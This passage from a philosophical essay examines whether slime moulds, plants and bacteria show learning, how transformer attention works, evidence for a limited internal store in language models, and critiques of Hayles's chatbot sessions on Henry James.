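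This fits the workable reading of selection, because a slime mould's response to slime depends on what else is available. But the rule "go where there is less slime" would produce both results. The second result shows that slime does not stop a slime mould from advancing, which is weaker than showing that it chooses in any richer sense.

The second experiment used a problem from robotics. A robot that always heads towards its goal gets stuck in a U-shaped obstacle because it must first move away from the goal to get out. Reid and colleagues placed a U-shaped piece of plastic film between a slime mould and a well of glucose solution. The glucose spread through the agar under the film and drew the slime mould into the trap, but the mould could not cross the film's dry surface.

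On clean agar, 96% of 24 slime moulds reached the glucose within 120 hours. Another 24 started on agar already coated in slime, so that their own trails no longer stood out, and only 33% reached it. They moved at about the same speed as the others but spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already crossed. Without the trap, the coating made no detectable difference to how quickly slime moulds found the glucose, so it had not simply hidden the scent of the food.

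The slime mould changes the source of its later inputs and navigates much better as a result. In this respect it goes further than the *E. coli* colony that creates gradients by eating. But the experiments don't show that it leaves slime *in order to* find its way later, since it leaves slime wherever it crawls, including where a trail is no use to it.

It is also doubtful that the slime mould learns anything in the trap. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* extends the idea of learning to single cells by defining it as a change in a system's internal state in response to a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in how the system responds to the same stimulus. In the trap, the change is in the agar, and as far as these experiments show, the slime mould responds to slime in the same way at the first encounter and the last. In the Y-maze, the slime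 came from another culture of the same stock, not from the individual being tested. Someone painting a fence can likewise see which boards are done without remembering having painted them, even if a neighbour painted half of them.

There is better evidence of a change inside the slime mould's body. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of cognition in *Physarum*, describes how tubes that carry fluid through the body thicken near food while others shrink. The resulting pattern stores the direction of the food and can affect how the slime mould responds to new food in the same direction.

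### Leaves that stop folding

The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves within seconds when something disturbs it, probably as a defence against animals that would eat it. But photosynthesis falls by up to 40% while the leaves are shut. In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues tested whether the plant would stop folding if a disturbance repeatedly proved harmless. Psychologists call this habituation and often consider it the simplest form of learning. For example, people who move next to a railway line habituate when they stop noticing the trains.

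The researchers dropped potted plants 15 cm onto a foam base 60 times in a row, and gave each plant seven such runs in a day. Half of the 56 plants lived in dim light and half in brighter light. Leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and by the end of training they no longer closed when the plants were dropped. The plants in dim light, which had less light to waste, habituated faster.

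An exhausted plant would also stop folding its leaves. To rule out exhaustion, Gagliano and colleagues put the trained plants on a shaking plate for five seconds, and the leaves folded. When they dropped the plants again ten minutes later, the leaves stayed open as before.

In a published commentary, Biegler objected that fatigue might still explain part of the data and that the experiment had left out several standard tests of habituation. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017), in *Plants learn and remember*, replied that exhausted leaves could not have closed when the plants were shaken, and that the study had never been presented as including every test. The leaves' response to shaking rules out complete exhaustion, but partial fatigue is harder to exclude because a tired mechanism might still respond to a stronger or different disturbance.

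The evidence that the plants remembered their training is weaker than the evidence that they habituated. Six days after training, the plants in dim light kept their leaves as open as at the end of the training day, whereas the response had declined by 23% in the plants in brighter light. But the researchers measured the leaves only after each run of 60 drops, so, as they concede, the plants might have forgotten the training and quickly habituated again during the run. They noticed that some plants now reopened after two or three drops, which suggests that some effect of the training had lasted.

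Hayles cites the most striking result, that plants trained in dim light still showed the habituated response after a month undisturbed in brighter light. After the first run of the new test, their leaves were about as open as at the end of the original training. But they were also about as open as after the first run of that training, when the plants had no earlier runs to remember. In these plants, a month-old memory would look much the same as fast new habituation.

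### Peas in a maze

Associative learning is more demanding than habituation because the learner has to connect two things. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound because food had regularly followed it. In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues looked for associative learning in pea seedlings, which naturally grow towards blue light.

Each seedling grew in the dark at the base of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew and a blue light came on for an hour, and the side of the light varied between sessions. The fan was always on the same side as the light for one group and on the opposite side for the other. On the fourth day, when the seedlings had to grow into one arm or the other, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The researchers placed the fan so that, if the training pattern held, the light would be in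 the arm that had not been lit last. Another 19 seedlings got neither fan nor light.

All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew towards where the light had last shone. Among the others, 62% of the first group grew towards the fan and 69% of the second group grew away from it, as expected if they had learned what the fan meant. In a further experiment, training worked only during the plants' daytime. At other times, 47% and 20% of the seedlings followed the fan.

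With 13 seedlings in each group, those percentages come to eight and nine plants. A fair coin would produce 17 or more heads in 26 tosses about one time in twelve, so these plants alone are weak evidence that the fan guided their growth. The result depends on the contrast with the undisturbed seedlings, which all followed the last light. But a fan that only disrupted growth towards the light, leaving the seedlings to grow at random, would produce a similar contrast.

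Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, raised this possibility and repeated the experiment with more plants. The person who recorded the results did not know which treatment each plant had received. When the fan had been on the same side as the light, Markel compared 61 seedlings with 60 controls and found no significant difference. He also found none when the fan had been on the opposite side, with 42 seedlings and 40 controls. Unlike the original controls, his showed only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been. He also had to use a different variety of pea, and he excluded about 40% of his plants because they had grown too fast or too slowly.

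The main dispute is over the weak response to light. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, argued that a plant cannot learn to associate a signal with light if light itself does not reliably attract it, just as a dog that didn't salivate at food could not learn to salivate at a bell. They suspected that stray light was the cause, because Markel had kept his plants close together in a small cabinet, whereas theirs had stood about 20 cm apart in a dark room.

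Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, conceded that his plants had received more background light but thought the difference too small to explain the result. The original finding surprised him. Seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant often used in research, have barely begun to bend towards light after an hour, yet Gagliano's peas had all grown towards the light they received in a single hour, after several hours of light from changing directions. He did not claim to have shown that plants cannot learn.

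If Markel's plants did not follow the light, his experiment was an equally poor test of learning and of whether a fan disrupts growth towards light. But an effect is not yet established if it depends on a response that another laboratory could not reproduce. *Debunking a myth*, which argues against plant consciousness, cites a review of earlier experiments on associative learning in plants, mostly from the 1960s, which found that no positive result had been replicated. The later review *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* still gives the pea result as an example of associative learning.

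According to *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, disputes about plant intelligence seem to be more about how to interpret the evidence than about the evidence itself. That is true of some cases. Wounding an *Arabidopsis* leaf triggers waves of calcium that signal distant parts of the plant to switch on their defences. Nobody seriously doubts this, and researchers disagree only about whether to call it cognition. With the peas, though, they disagree about whether the effect exists.

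### Bacteria prepared for the next sugar

*E. coli* travelling through a mammal's gut meets the sugar lactose first and maltose later. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) showed that its gene regulation matches this order. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting lactose and partly switches on those for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on the lactose genes. National Geographic's *Microcosm Week* reports that this preparation helps, because bacteria that have already met lactose grow faster on maltose, and other sugars give them no such advantage.

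The researchers then grew bacteria on lactose without ever following it with maltose. After 500 generations, lactose no longer switched on the maltose genes. Pavlov's dogs also stopped salivating once the food stopped coming, but each dog changed during its own lifetime. The bacterial population changed as mutants that did not waste energy on unneeded proteins replaced the others. Yitzhak Pilpel, who led the research, says in the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009) that evolution takes the place of conditioned learning, with a similar end result.

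Hayles counts the response as an adaptation because it works through genetic change. But she also thinks it blurs the boundary with learning, because she believes the bacteria evolved it in the laboratory within a few generations. The bacteria already had the response when the experiment began, and they evolved to lose it in the laboratory. A later experiment supports her point better. The Institute for Systems Biology's *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (2017) describes yeast that researchers repeatedly exposed to caffeine and then to a toxin. Within as few as 50 generations, the yeast evolved to use caffeine as a cue to prepare for the toxin.

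Even when evolution is fast, the individual bacterium does not learn. It inherits a rule that fits the gut, and would keep following it if the order of the sugars changed. It therefore meets Hayles's criterion of anticipation but not her criterion of learning. She is not entirely consistent, because when she explains how organisms model their surroundings, she allows that they may have learned either as individuals or "through evolutionary time as a species". If evolution counted as learning, any inherited response that fits its environment would count too, and there would be no distinction between cognition and adaptation.

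### The argument from parity

Reid and colleagues took the U-shaped trap from robotics, where engineers had already found that a robot with a memory of its immediate surroundings can escape. A robot that left chalk marks on the floor and turned away from them would escape in much the same way as the slime mould. If the slime mould's escape shows memory, the robot's should too.

This is an argument from parity, and it applies to cognition in general:

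1. Some organisms without brains are cognitive.
2. They are cognitive because of what they do with information.
3. Some machines do the same.
4. Therefore, those machines are cognitive.

The experiments support the first premise unevenly, but the argument depends mainly on the second. Slime moulds and plants can show at most that cognition does not require neurons. It might still require something else they share, such as a metabolism. Similarly, bats and beetles show that flight doesn't require feathers, but they all have wings. Hayles cites the biologists Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin, who argue that many kinds of living and artificial material could support cognitive abilities. The argument from parity would need independent reasons for that claim, because brainless organisms are all alive and so can't show that artificial material could support cognition.

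The third premise depends on how detailed a match "the same" requires. The chalk-marking robot and the slime mould both avoid marked ground, but only the slime mould extends its body towards energy it needs. Ned Block's machine shows why the description can't be too coarse, because it matches a person's conversation just by looking up stored replies. The argument from parity therefore needs a description that excludes Block's machine without simply requiring the system to be alive.

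One reasonable definition of learning is an internal change followed by an appropriate change in response. It would apply to some machines, and it already applies to *E. coli*, whose methyl groups alter its response to a given concentration of aspartate. However, the definition still needs a criterion for which changes in response are appropriate.

SIRAL has the same gap. Hayles introduced it as a test of a *living organism's* behaviour, and she calls the criteria "modified" when she extends it to large language models.

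### The argument from life

It is fairly clear what "appropriate" means for *Mimosa*. A plant that keeps folding its leaves at harmless drops loses light it needs, so it does better to ignore them. The robot loses nothing by staying in the trap, and its failure matters only to the engineer who wanted it to reach the other side.

The argument from life starts from this difference. Organisms qualify as cognitive because they maintain themselves, so what they detect can be good or bad for them. This applies the enactive condition of normativity to cognition. For the argument to work, self-maintenance must be what gives information its meaning, not just a feature that all the cognitive systems studied so far happen to share, and the machines in question must lack it. A robot that rebuilds itself might have it, so the argument counts more against present machines than against machines in general.

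On Hayles's view, self-maintenance is not sufficient for cognition. Pflüger's frog was still a living body, and wiping off acid protected it, but she denies that the wiping was cognitive. Someone who accepts the argument from life therefore needs a further condition, such as flexibility or learning, to decide which of an organism's many useful responses are cognitive.

Hayles accepts that language models do not produce and maintain themselves, but she questions whether life should be defined that way. She cites the scientist Sara Walker, who counts as life everything that the universe can produce only through evolution and selection. By this definition, AI belongs to the lineage of life because evolved creatures made it and continue to supply what it needs. A teaspoon also belongs to that lineage, although nothing can go well or badly for it. The wider definition may help in studying where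 complicated objects come from, but it does not answer the argument from life, in which life matters because things can go well or badly for a living system.

### Degrees of cognition

One could also give every system a degree of cognition instead of drawing a line between systems with and without it. Damiani asked Hayles whether her framework describes a spectrum, and she agreed that it does. *On Having No Head* takes a similar approach to goals, treating the slime mould as a "base case" from which to understand goal-directed activity in cells, bodies and whole animals. This approach has some appeal because attempts to draw a line have often run into difficulties. For example, hatching turned out to be more flexible than biologists had thought, and Pflüger's frog could switch legs.

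A spectrum requires a way to order systems. The slime mould can get around an obstacle that would defeat a simple robot, but in the trap it relies on a mark outside its body. *Mimosa* cannot move from place to place, but its own response changes with experience. SIRAL doesn't explain how to weigh navigation against habituation, so it provides no way to determine which of them is more cognitive. Rating each system on several abilities would be more informative, though the result would no longer be a single scale.

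Anyone who holds the graded view also has to say whether some things have no cognition at all. Hayles thinks that thermostats and the brainless frog have none. Someone who instead attributes a little cognition to a thermostat must explain what that means beyond the fact that it responds to temperature.

A criterion that nearly everything meets explains little. In the interview, Hayles says that all life forms, even viruses, have some cognitive capabilities because they must process, interpret and act on information to survive. This criterion is much easier to meet than SIRAL, which also requires anticipation and learning. If being alive is enough, calling a slime mould cognitive adds nothing to calling it alive, and does not explain how it escapes the trap, which it does by avoiding the slime trail it leaves behind. The same problem arises when memory means only storing and retrieving information,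 a definition that *Thoughts from the forest floor* accepts and applies to both brains and computers.

Defenders of broad criteria can reply that a shared vocabulary leads researchers to ask better questions. Gagliano and colleagues shook their plants because researchers use a similar test to distinguish habituation from fatigue in animals, and the result showed something about *Mimosa* that watching its leaves stop folding would not have. But this benefit came from the narrow concept of habituation, which has tests that a plant can fail, just as Markel's peas failed a test for associative learning. A criterion that required only being alive would not provide such a test, because every organism would meet it.

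## The attention mechanism inside a language model

Engineers took the word "attention" from psychology but, unlike the biologists who borrowed "habituation", did not adopt the tests that went with it. They use the word for a calculation, so any program that performs this calculation has an attention mechanism, whether or not the program does anything a psychologist would recognise as attending.

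Attention calculates the weight that each earlier token has in a language model's representation of the current one. Some translation programs already used it when *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that relies on attention alone to relate the words of a text to one another. Today's chatbots are based on that design. Because the weights depend on the text, attention is clearly a form of input-dependent weighting, but it is less clear that it selects anything in a sense that bears on agency.

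### How the calculation works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The original 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per token, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used 12,288. Apart from an adjustment for its position, a token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. "Bank" therefore starts the same in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", and the model has to use the neighbouring words to tell the two meanings apart.

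The model computes three vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The query is like what someone is looking for in a filing cabinet, the keys are like the labels on the folders, and the values are like their contents. But the attention mechanism takes something from every folder, and more from those whose labels better match the query.

To update "bank" in "the river bank", the model goes through four steps.

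1. It compares the query of "bank" with the key of each token by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The result, called a dot product, is high when the vectors point in similar directions.
2. It divides each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key. Longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, and very large ones would make the weights so extreme that training could hardly adjust them.
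3. It turns the resulting scores into weights with a function called the softmax, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Vaswani and colleagues write this for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in the matrices Q, K and V:

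Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose each key has four numbers, and the query of "bank" has dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys of "the", "river" and "bank". Dividing these by √4 gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. Suppose each value has only two numbers, one for water and one for money.

| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
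| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (2, 0) |
| bank | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The mixture comes to about 1.6 for water and 0.2 for money. The model transforms this mixture once more and adds it to the vector that "bank" already had, which moves the representation towards the meaning "side of a river". If "savings" replaced "river" and had the same score but a value of (0, 2), the mixture would be about 0.2 for water and 1.6 for money, and "bank" would move towards finance. In practice, "savings" would have its own key, so the weights would change too. The numbers in a real model's vectors rarely have such clear meanings.

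A model that generates text also sets the attention scores of all tokens after the current one to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. In "the bank of the river", the representation at "bank" therefore cannot include information from "river", and the model can combine the two words only at "river" or a later token.

An attention head consists of one set of queries, keys and values. A single head averages over everything it draws on, which blurs distinctions, so Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side. They found that different heads learned different tasks, some apparently related to grammar. Designers choose the number of heads, and the models listed in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) have between 8 and 128. In many of these models, several sets of queries share one set of keys and values.

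After the attention step, each token's vector passes separately through a small neural network, and the next layer repeats both steps on the updated vectors. After the final layer, the model uses a second softmax to turn the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

### What training fixes and what the text changes

Training sets the matrices that turn a token's vector into its query, key and value. These matrices and the small neural networks between the rounds of attention are then the same for every text. The scores, attention weights and mixtures depend on the input. So do the queries, keys and values, especially in later layers, where the vector for "river" already contains information from the words before it.

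A trained head is a fixed rule that produces different attention weights for different texts, much as the chemistry of *E. coli* is fixed but its sensitivity to aspartate varies.

Transformers also contain some fixed filtering, which doesn't depend on what the text is about. GPT-3's context window held at most 2,048 tokens, and its designers limited attention in alternate layers to a band of nearby tokens.

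### Wu's account of selection for action

The philosopher Wayne Wu starts from the problem that an agent has many inputs that could guide many responses. Someone who sits down at a kitchen table may see a cup, a ringing phone and a newspaper, and she could pick up any of them, push it away or talk about it. On Wu's account, acting means settling on one of these possible links between input and response, as when the position of the cup guides her hand. Attention is the selection of the input that guides the response, so it is part of acting and not a stage before it. When a doctor taps her knee, the tap leads to only one response, so there is nothing to settle and the kick is not an action.

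Her intention usually determines which object guides her action. If she sat down to drink her tea, she may see both the cup and the newspaper, but only the cup guides her hand.

A single attention head does not settle on a path in this sense. At "bank", it takes 67% of its mixture from "river" and the rest from the other two words. Even if the scores were 0, 20 and 10, which would give "river" more than 99.99% of the weight, the head would still only add up weighted values. It has many inputs but no alternative responses. This does not count against the model as a whole, since a person can attend to the cup even though no single neuron in their visual cortex does.

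Generating a whole token fits Wu's description better. The context window may contain thousands of tokens that could influence the output, and the model produces one token from a large vocabulary (about 37,000 tokens in the English–German model of 2017). The links between inputs and outputs are also flexible. When a user pastes in a recipe, the ingredients guide the output if she asks for a shopping list, and the cooking times guide it if she asks how long dinner will take.

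The model only computes probabilities, and separate software draws a token at random. This does not seem to rule out that the system can act, because the software can also take the most probable token every time, and it would be odd if that setting decided the question. People also sometimes choose arbitrarily, as when they take one of two identical tins from a shelf.

A more serious problem is how to count inputs. If the whole text in the window is one input, the model responds to it with one fixed set of probabilities, and this looks more like the knee reflex. If each token is a separate input, there are many possible paths. The same problem arises for people, because we could also count the entire state of a person's brain and surroundings as one input to whatever she does next. A fair comparison keeps the object the same and varies the goal. The woman at the table responds differently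 to the same cup depending on what she intends, and the model responds differently to the same recipe depending on the instruction.

However, her intention is a state of hers, while the instruction is more text that somebody typed. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models generate their own goals. Wu's account doesn't obviously require agents to do so, since a waiter who brings what a customer ordered is acting even though the customer chose the dish. But the waiter forms an intention to bring it. For the model to have something similar, the instruction would have to produce a state inside it that controls which information guides the output. We cannot tell from the attention weights alone whether this happens.

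### Limits on human attention

Human attention is limited. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain the limits with a theory they helped to develop, in which the brain does most of its work unconsciously, in specialised processes that run in parallel. A small amount of information enters a "global workspace", where all these processes can use it, and being conscious of something means having it in this workspace. The workspace can handle only one representation at a time. People concentrating on one thing can therefore fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, and dealing with one task can delay the perception of something else by hundreds of milliseconds. Most estimates put the capacity of working memory at three or four items.

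The attention mechanism has no such bottleneck. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that it computes the weights for all the tokens in parallel. In a layer without banding, a token from the first line is as accessible as the preceding one. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that this gives a language model a very different sense of time. A person who has forgotten how a paragraph began has to look back at it. The transformer is limited by the amount of computation, because it compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons.

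The weights in a head add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others get less, which is a kind of competition. In a long text, a relevant word therefore needs a much higher score to get most of the weight. A word with a score of 2 gets 67% of the weight in "the river bank", but it would get less than 1% among a thousand other tokens with scores of 0. With a score of 10, it would get about 96%. But each head has its own weights to distribute, and the largest GPT-3 has thousands of heads, so a token that gets little weight in one head can get a lot in another. A person who misses the gorilla, by contrast, has no second workspace where it might register.

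Current goals also partly control human attention. Someone looking for her keys notices small shiny objects that she would otherwise ignore. In a transformer, the query at one position can reflect an instruction from earlier in the text, because previous rounds of attention have mixed information from the instruction into that position. This could produce a similar effect, but finding out whether it does requires evidence about what the vectors represent.

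### A limited store in the middle layers

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported such evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, and repeated the main tests on two others. They looked for internal states that the model could put into words if a prompt called for it. To find them, they calculated how a small change to a token's vector in a given layer would affect the vectors in the final layer, from which the model predicts its output:

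J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector in layer ℓ at position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to individual texts. The result links each token in the vocabulary to a direction in the model's internal space, and Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

The contents of the J-space help prepare the next word and also serve as intermediate steps in working out an answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers represent "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of the prompts that required an intermediate step.

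Different processes also use the same J-space contents. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language, but after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. With the same change, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Routine prediction evidently uses the information in another form and doesn't need the J-space.

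The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors, and about 25 of its directions are active at a time. That is well above three or four, but several directions often belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared within the first few words, including animals it had not yet read, which suggests that it was representing the category rather than the separate items. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

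Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model a vector that blended the names of two countries. The early layers tracked the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the network, the vectors sat close to one country or the other and switched sharply when the blend crossed a threshold. Dehaene and Naccache expect an all-or-nothing switch of this kind in the brain when something enters the workspace. They think the similarity is not yet fully established, although holding a concept in mind made the model moderately worse at arithmetic.

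According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic invited the two commentators to respond, and their theory inspired much of the research. The researchers were studying their own company's models, so neither they nor the commentators are entirely disinterested. The experiments in which replacing a state changes the model's answer are still strong evidence, because they show that the model uses these states, not just that people can read them.

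This shows a limited shared store inside the model, but the exact limit is uncertain. The method only finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the figure of six depends on how prominent a word must be to count as present. The store also limits the model less than the workspace limits a person. When the researchers suppressed most of the J-space, the model could still find and copy answers from a passage about as well as before. A word that drops out of the store remains in the context window, where the attention mechanism can still reach it, whereas someone who has only heard a list read aloud has no copy to go back to.

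Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying the store's contents from one position to another. In one test, the researchers planted a concept in the model's vectors and asked the model whether it detected anything. The model named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads. Switching them off changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. In this model, then, the attention mechanism helps to supply the limited store and is not itself the bottleneck.

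There is evidence that current goals also control what enters the J-space. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space. Telling the model to ignore a topic made the topic less prominent than telling it to concentrate on it, but more prominent than not mentioning it at all. People have similar trouble when they try not to think of a white bear. The control can also be indirect. "Adjective" appeared in the J-space when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next in a passage, but not when they asked only for the next word, although the model correctly produced an adjective.

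These results supply some of what was missing from the test of Wu's account. An instruction produces a state inside the model that affects which information guides the output. In a further experiment, such a state influenced the output over several tokens. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model represented "fight" before starting the next line, which it then wrote as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also changed the word before it.

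Shaping earlier steps to fit a later one is part of what intentions do in people. On the intentional stance, that may be enough to say the model has a plan. A realist about mental states would also want to know, for instance, whether the model would find another way to its rhyme if something blocked the first one. The evidence supports the claim that generating text involves selection of roughly the kind Wu describes, and that this selection depends on the whole network, not just the attention weights.

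### Hayles's description of the mechanism

In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles describes transformers to argue that language models are cognitive systems. Her description contains several small errors. She says GPT-3 has 99 attention heads running in parallel, but the largest version has 96 heads in each of 96 layers, or 9,216 in all. Only the heads within a layer run in parallel, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

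She also says that the heads calculate the probability of a word given the other words. The heads calculate weights, which resemble probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1, but a weight of 0.67 for "river" doesn't mean that "river" is 67% likely. The model calculates the probabilities of words only at the end, with the second softmax. Finally, she says that the model adds dot products together "to create a value". The model creates the values by multiplying the tokens' vectors by a separate matrix. The dot products determine how much of each value goes into the mixture.

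Most of her argument survives these corrections. She holds that language models meet a modified version of her SIRAL criteria because they respond differently in different contexts, anticipate how people will react and learn from their training texts. None of this depends on the number of heads. One correction even helps her answer critics who say that these models only predict likely words, since the heads combine information from different parts of a text rather than predict words. The critics can still reply that this combining serves prediction.

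The confusion between weights and probabilities matters more for her criterion of interpretation, which requires a choice among options, where the choice could be wrong. A head only mixes the values it has, whereas calculating how likely various words were would already involve comparing alternatives. The attention mechanism alone therefore does not show that a model interprets anything. The experiment with blended country names is better evidence for her, because the network settles on one of two readings, and with a real ambiguous word it could settle on the wrong one.

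## A chatbot in conversation

A conversation with a chatbot is a long series of runs of the network, one for each token of each reply, occasionally interrupted by the user's messages.

### How a conversation proceeds

Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate how GPT-3 works with a short example. A user types "Elephants don't play". The software splits this into five tokens ("Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play"), and the model computes a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The software then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. "Chess" has a high probability, perhaps because "Elephants don't play chess" is the title of a famous paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, so less likely continuations such as "video games" come up more often. The software adds the chosen token to the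 text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends its turn or the reply reaches a length limit. The user's next message is added to the same text, and the model uses all of it to generate the next reply.

A chatbot therefore affects its own later inputs in two ways: its words become part of them, and they influence what the user types. If someone wants a pancake recipe and the chatbot asks how many people she is cooking for, the next input contains a number it would otherwise have lacked. Asking the question resembles the cook's choice of her next observation when she opens the oven door, but a printed form with a blank for "number of guests" would get the same number, and nobody thinks that the form wants to know. The chatbot differs from the form at least in that it can ask only when the answer would make a difference, and can adjust the quantities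 afterwards.

Only the text has to pass from one run to the next. The software saves some intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations, but it could recompute them all from the text. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the model has no internal state or memory, and they suggest that readers ask ChatGPT to think of a number and keep it secret. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and notes to himself.

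The claim that the system is purely reactive is too strong. In Anthropic's rhyming experiment, the model planned the end of a line before starting it, so it does have internal states that prepare later output. But it keeps no state between runs that the software could not reconstruct from the text.

### Sensing a conceptual environment

Hayles holds that ChatGPT meets a modified version of SIRAL, her five criteria for cognition. The main modification concerns sensing. Living things must sense their physical surroundings to survive, whereas a language model cannot sense even the computers it runs on. She says it instead senses a "conceptual environment" made up of the representations it constructs from the human-written texts in its training.

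Hayles thinks the model interprets this environment through networks of correlation. "Cat" lies close to "kitten", and the relation between them resembles the relation between "adult" and "child". "Grapes" relates to "cherries" as "purple" relates to "red", which encodes something about human eyesight. Larger networks connect these smaller ones, and she thinks this allows the model to draw inferences well beyond its training texts. It responds flexibly because its answers vary with the context, and even when someone repeats the same prompt. It anticipates because it can predict how people will react, for example when a friend has moved someone's glasses without telling her. It must also have learned, because otherwise it could not use language as people do.

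Hayles argues against Emily Bender and colleagues, who described language models as "stochastic parrots" whose texts have no meaning except what readers project onto them. Hayles reads them as assuming that words must be connected to real objects to mean anything. She replies that words also get their meaning from other words, since otherwise there would be no dictionaries.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a dictionary helps people who already know what some of its words refer to. Someone who knew no Chinese could study a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese for years without finding out which word means "tea". Hayles concedes part of this, saying that ChatGPT has a model of language but not of the world, and that it makes mistakes when real-world knowledge matters, such as how much a stack of coins weighs. But she may be conceding too much. Barandiaran and Almendros describe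 a view on which a model of enough human text is also, to some extent, a model of the world that the text describes. Researchers can measure how accurate such a model is and where it fails.

### The sessions on Henry James

In October 2024, Hayles discussed Henry James's *The Figure in the Carpet* (1896) with ChatGPT, which she identifies as version 3.5. In the story, the novelist Hugh Vereker tells the narrator, an unnamed young critic, that a single hidden idea runs through all his books, like a figure in a Persian carpet. Another critic, George Corvick, announces that he has found it but dies on his honeymoon before publishing it. His widow, Gwendolyn, won't tell the narrator, and after her death her second husband turns out to know nothing about it. Neither the narrator nor the reader ever learns the secret.

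Hayles chose the story because critics have never agreed on what it means. She also saw a parallel between its narrator and the chatbot. Human writing is full of the experience of being a self, and a language model can detect that pattern without having the experience, much as the narrator knows the figure exists but cannot see it.

She began each session by asking whether ChatGPT knew the story. It always said yes, but in one session its summary contained four errors. It called the young critic Hugh Vereker and said he was obsessed with a famous novelist, his friend and mentor, whose name James never reveals. In fact, the critic is not Vereker, his friend is not the novelist, and both the friend (Corvick) and the novelist (Vereker) have names. Two of these errors amount to one mistake, since giving the novelist's name to the critic leaves the novelist without one.

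Hayles suspects that the word "unnamed" caused the trouble. Critics call the narrator "the unnamed narrator", which works almost like a name, and she thinks this may have disrupted the model's handling of all the names in the story. The explanation is ingenious, but she did not test it. She could have compared ChatGPT's summaries of several other stories with unnamed narrators to its summaries of stories with named ones. In another session ChatGPT called the novelist "the Master", a phrase that Hayles says never appears in the story. She considers this a hallucination but also a fair inference about Vereker's standing. The model may instead have confused the story with another by James, *The Lesson of the Master*.

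Hayles later asked ChatGPT for interpretations. When she asked why Corvick could find the hidden meaning, it credited his "fresh perspective and an open mind". Hayles found little in the text to support this and thought the model had applied a general lesson from elsewhere. When she asked whether readers should concentrate on the characters' motives or the author's strategies, it did not choose one but replied that the two approaches were compatible. When she suggested that the hidden figure might be a joke, it agreed and gave three reasons, but softened "joke" to "playful commentary".

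ChatGPT's answer about how the story portrays the self impressed Hayles most. It pointed out, among other things, that the narrator's self-esteem depends on what others think of him, and that he wrongly assumes the second husband must know the secret. Hayles would have given a student an A for it. She also admired ChatGPT's seven-point list of advice for puzzled readers, which ended by telling them not to give up. She took this as a sign that it understood people's emotions.

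These sessions had no controls. Hayles doesn't say how many there were, and she combined them in her account because the answers overlapped so much. She chose which answers to quote and graded them herself, knowing where they came from. She didn't put the same questions to students or try a story that no critic had written about. Some of her questions were also leading. The chatbot agreed that the story could be a joke, but it might have agreed just as readily that it couldn't, and asking what a story says about the self is likely to produce an essay about the self.

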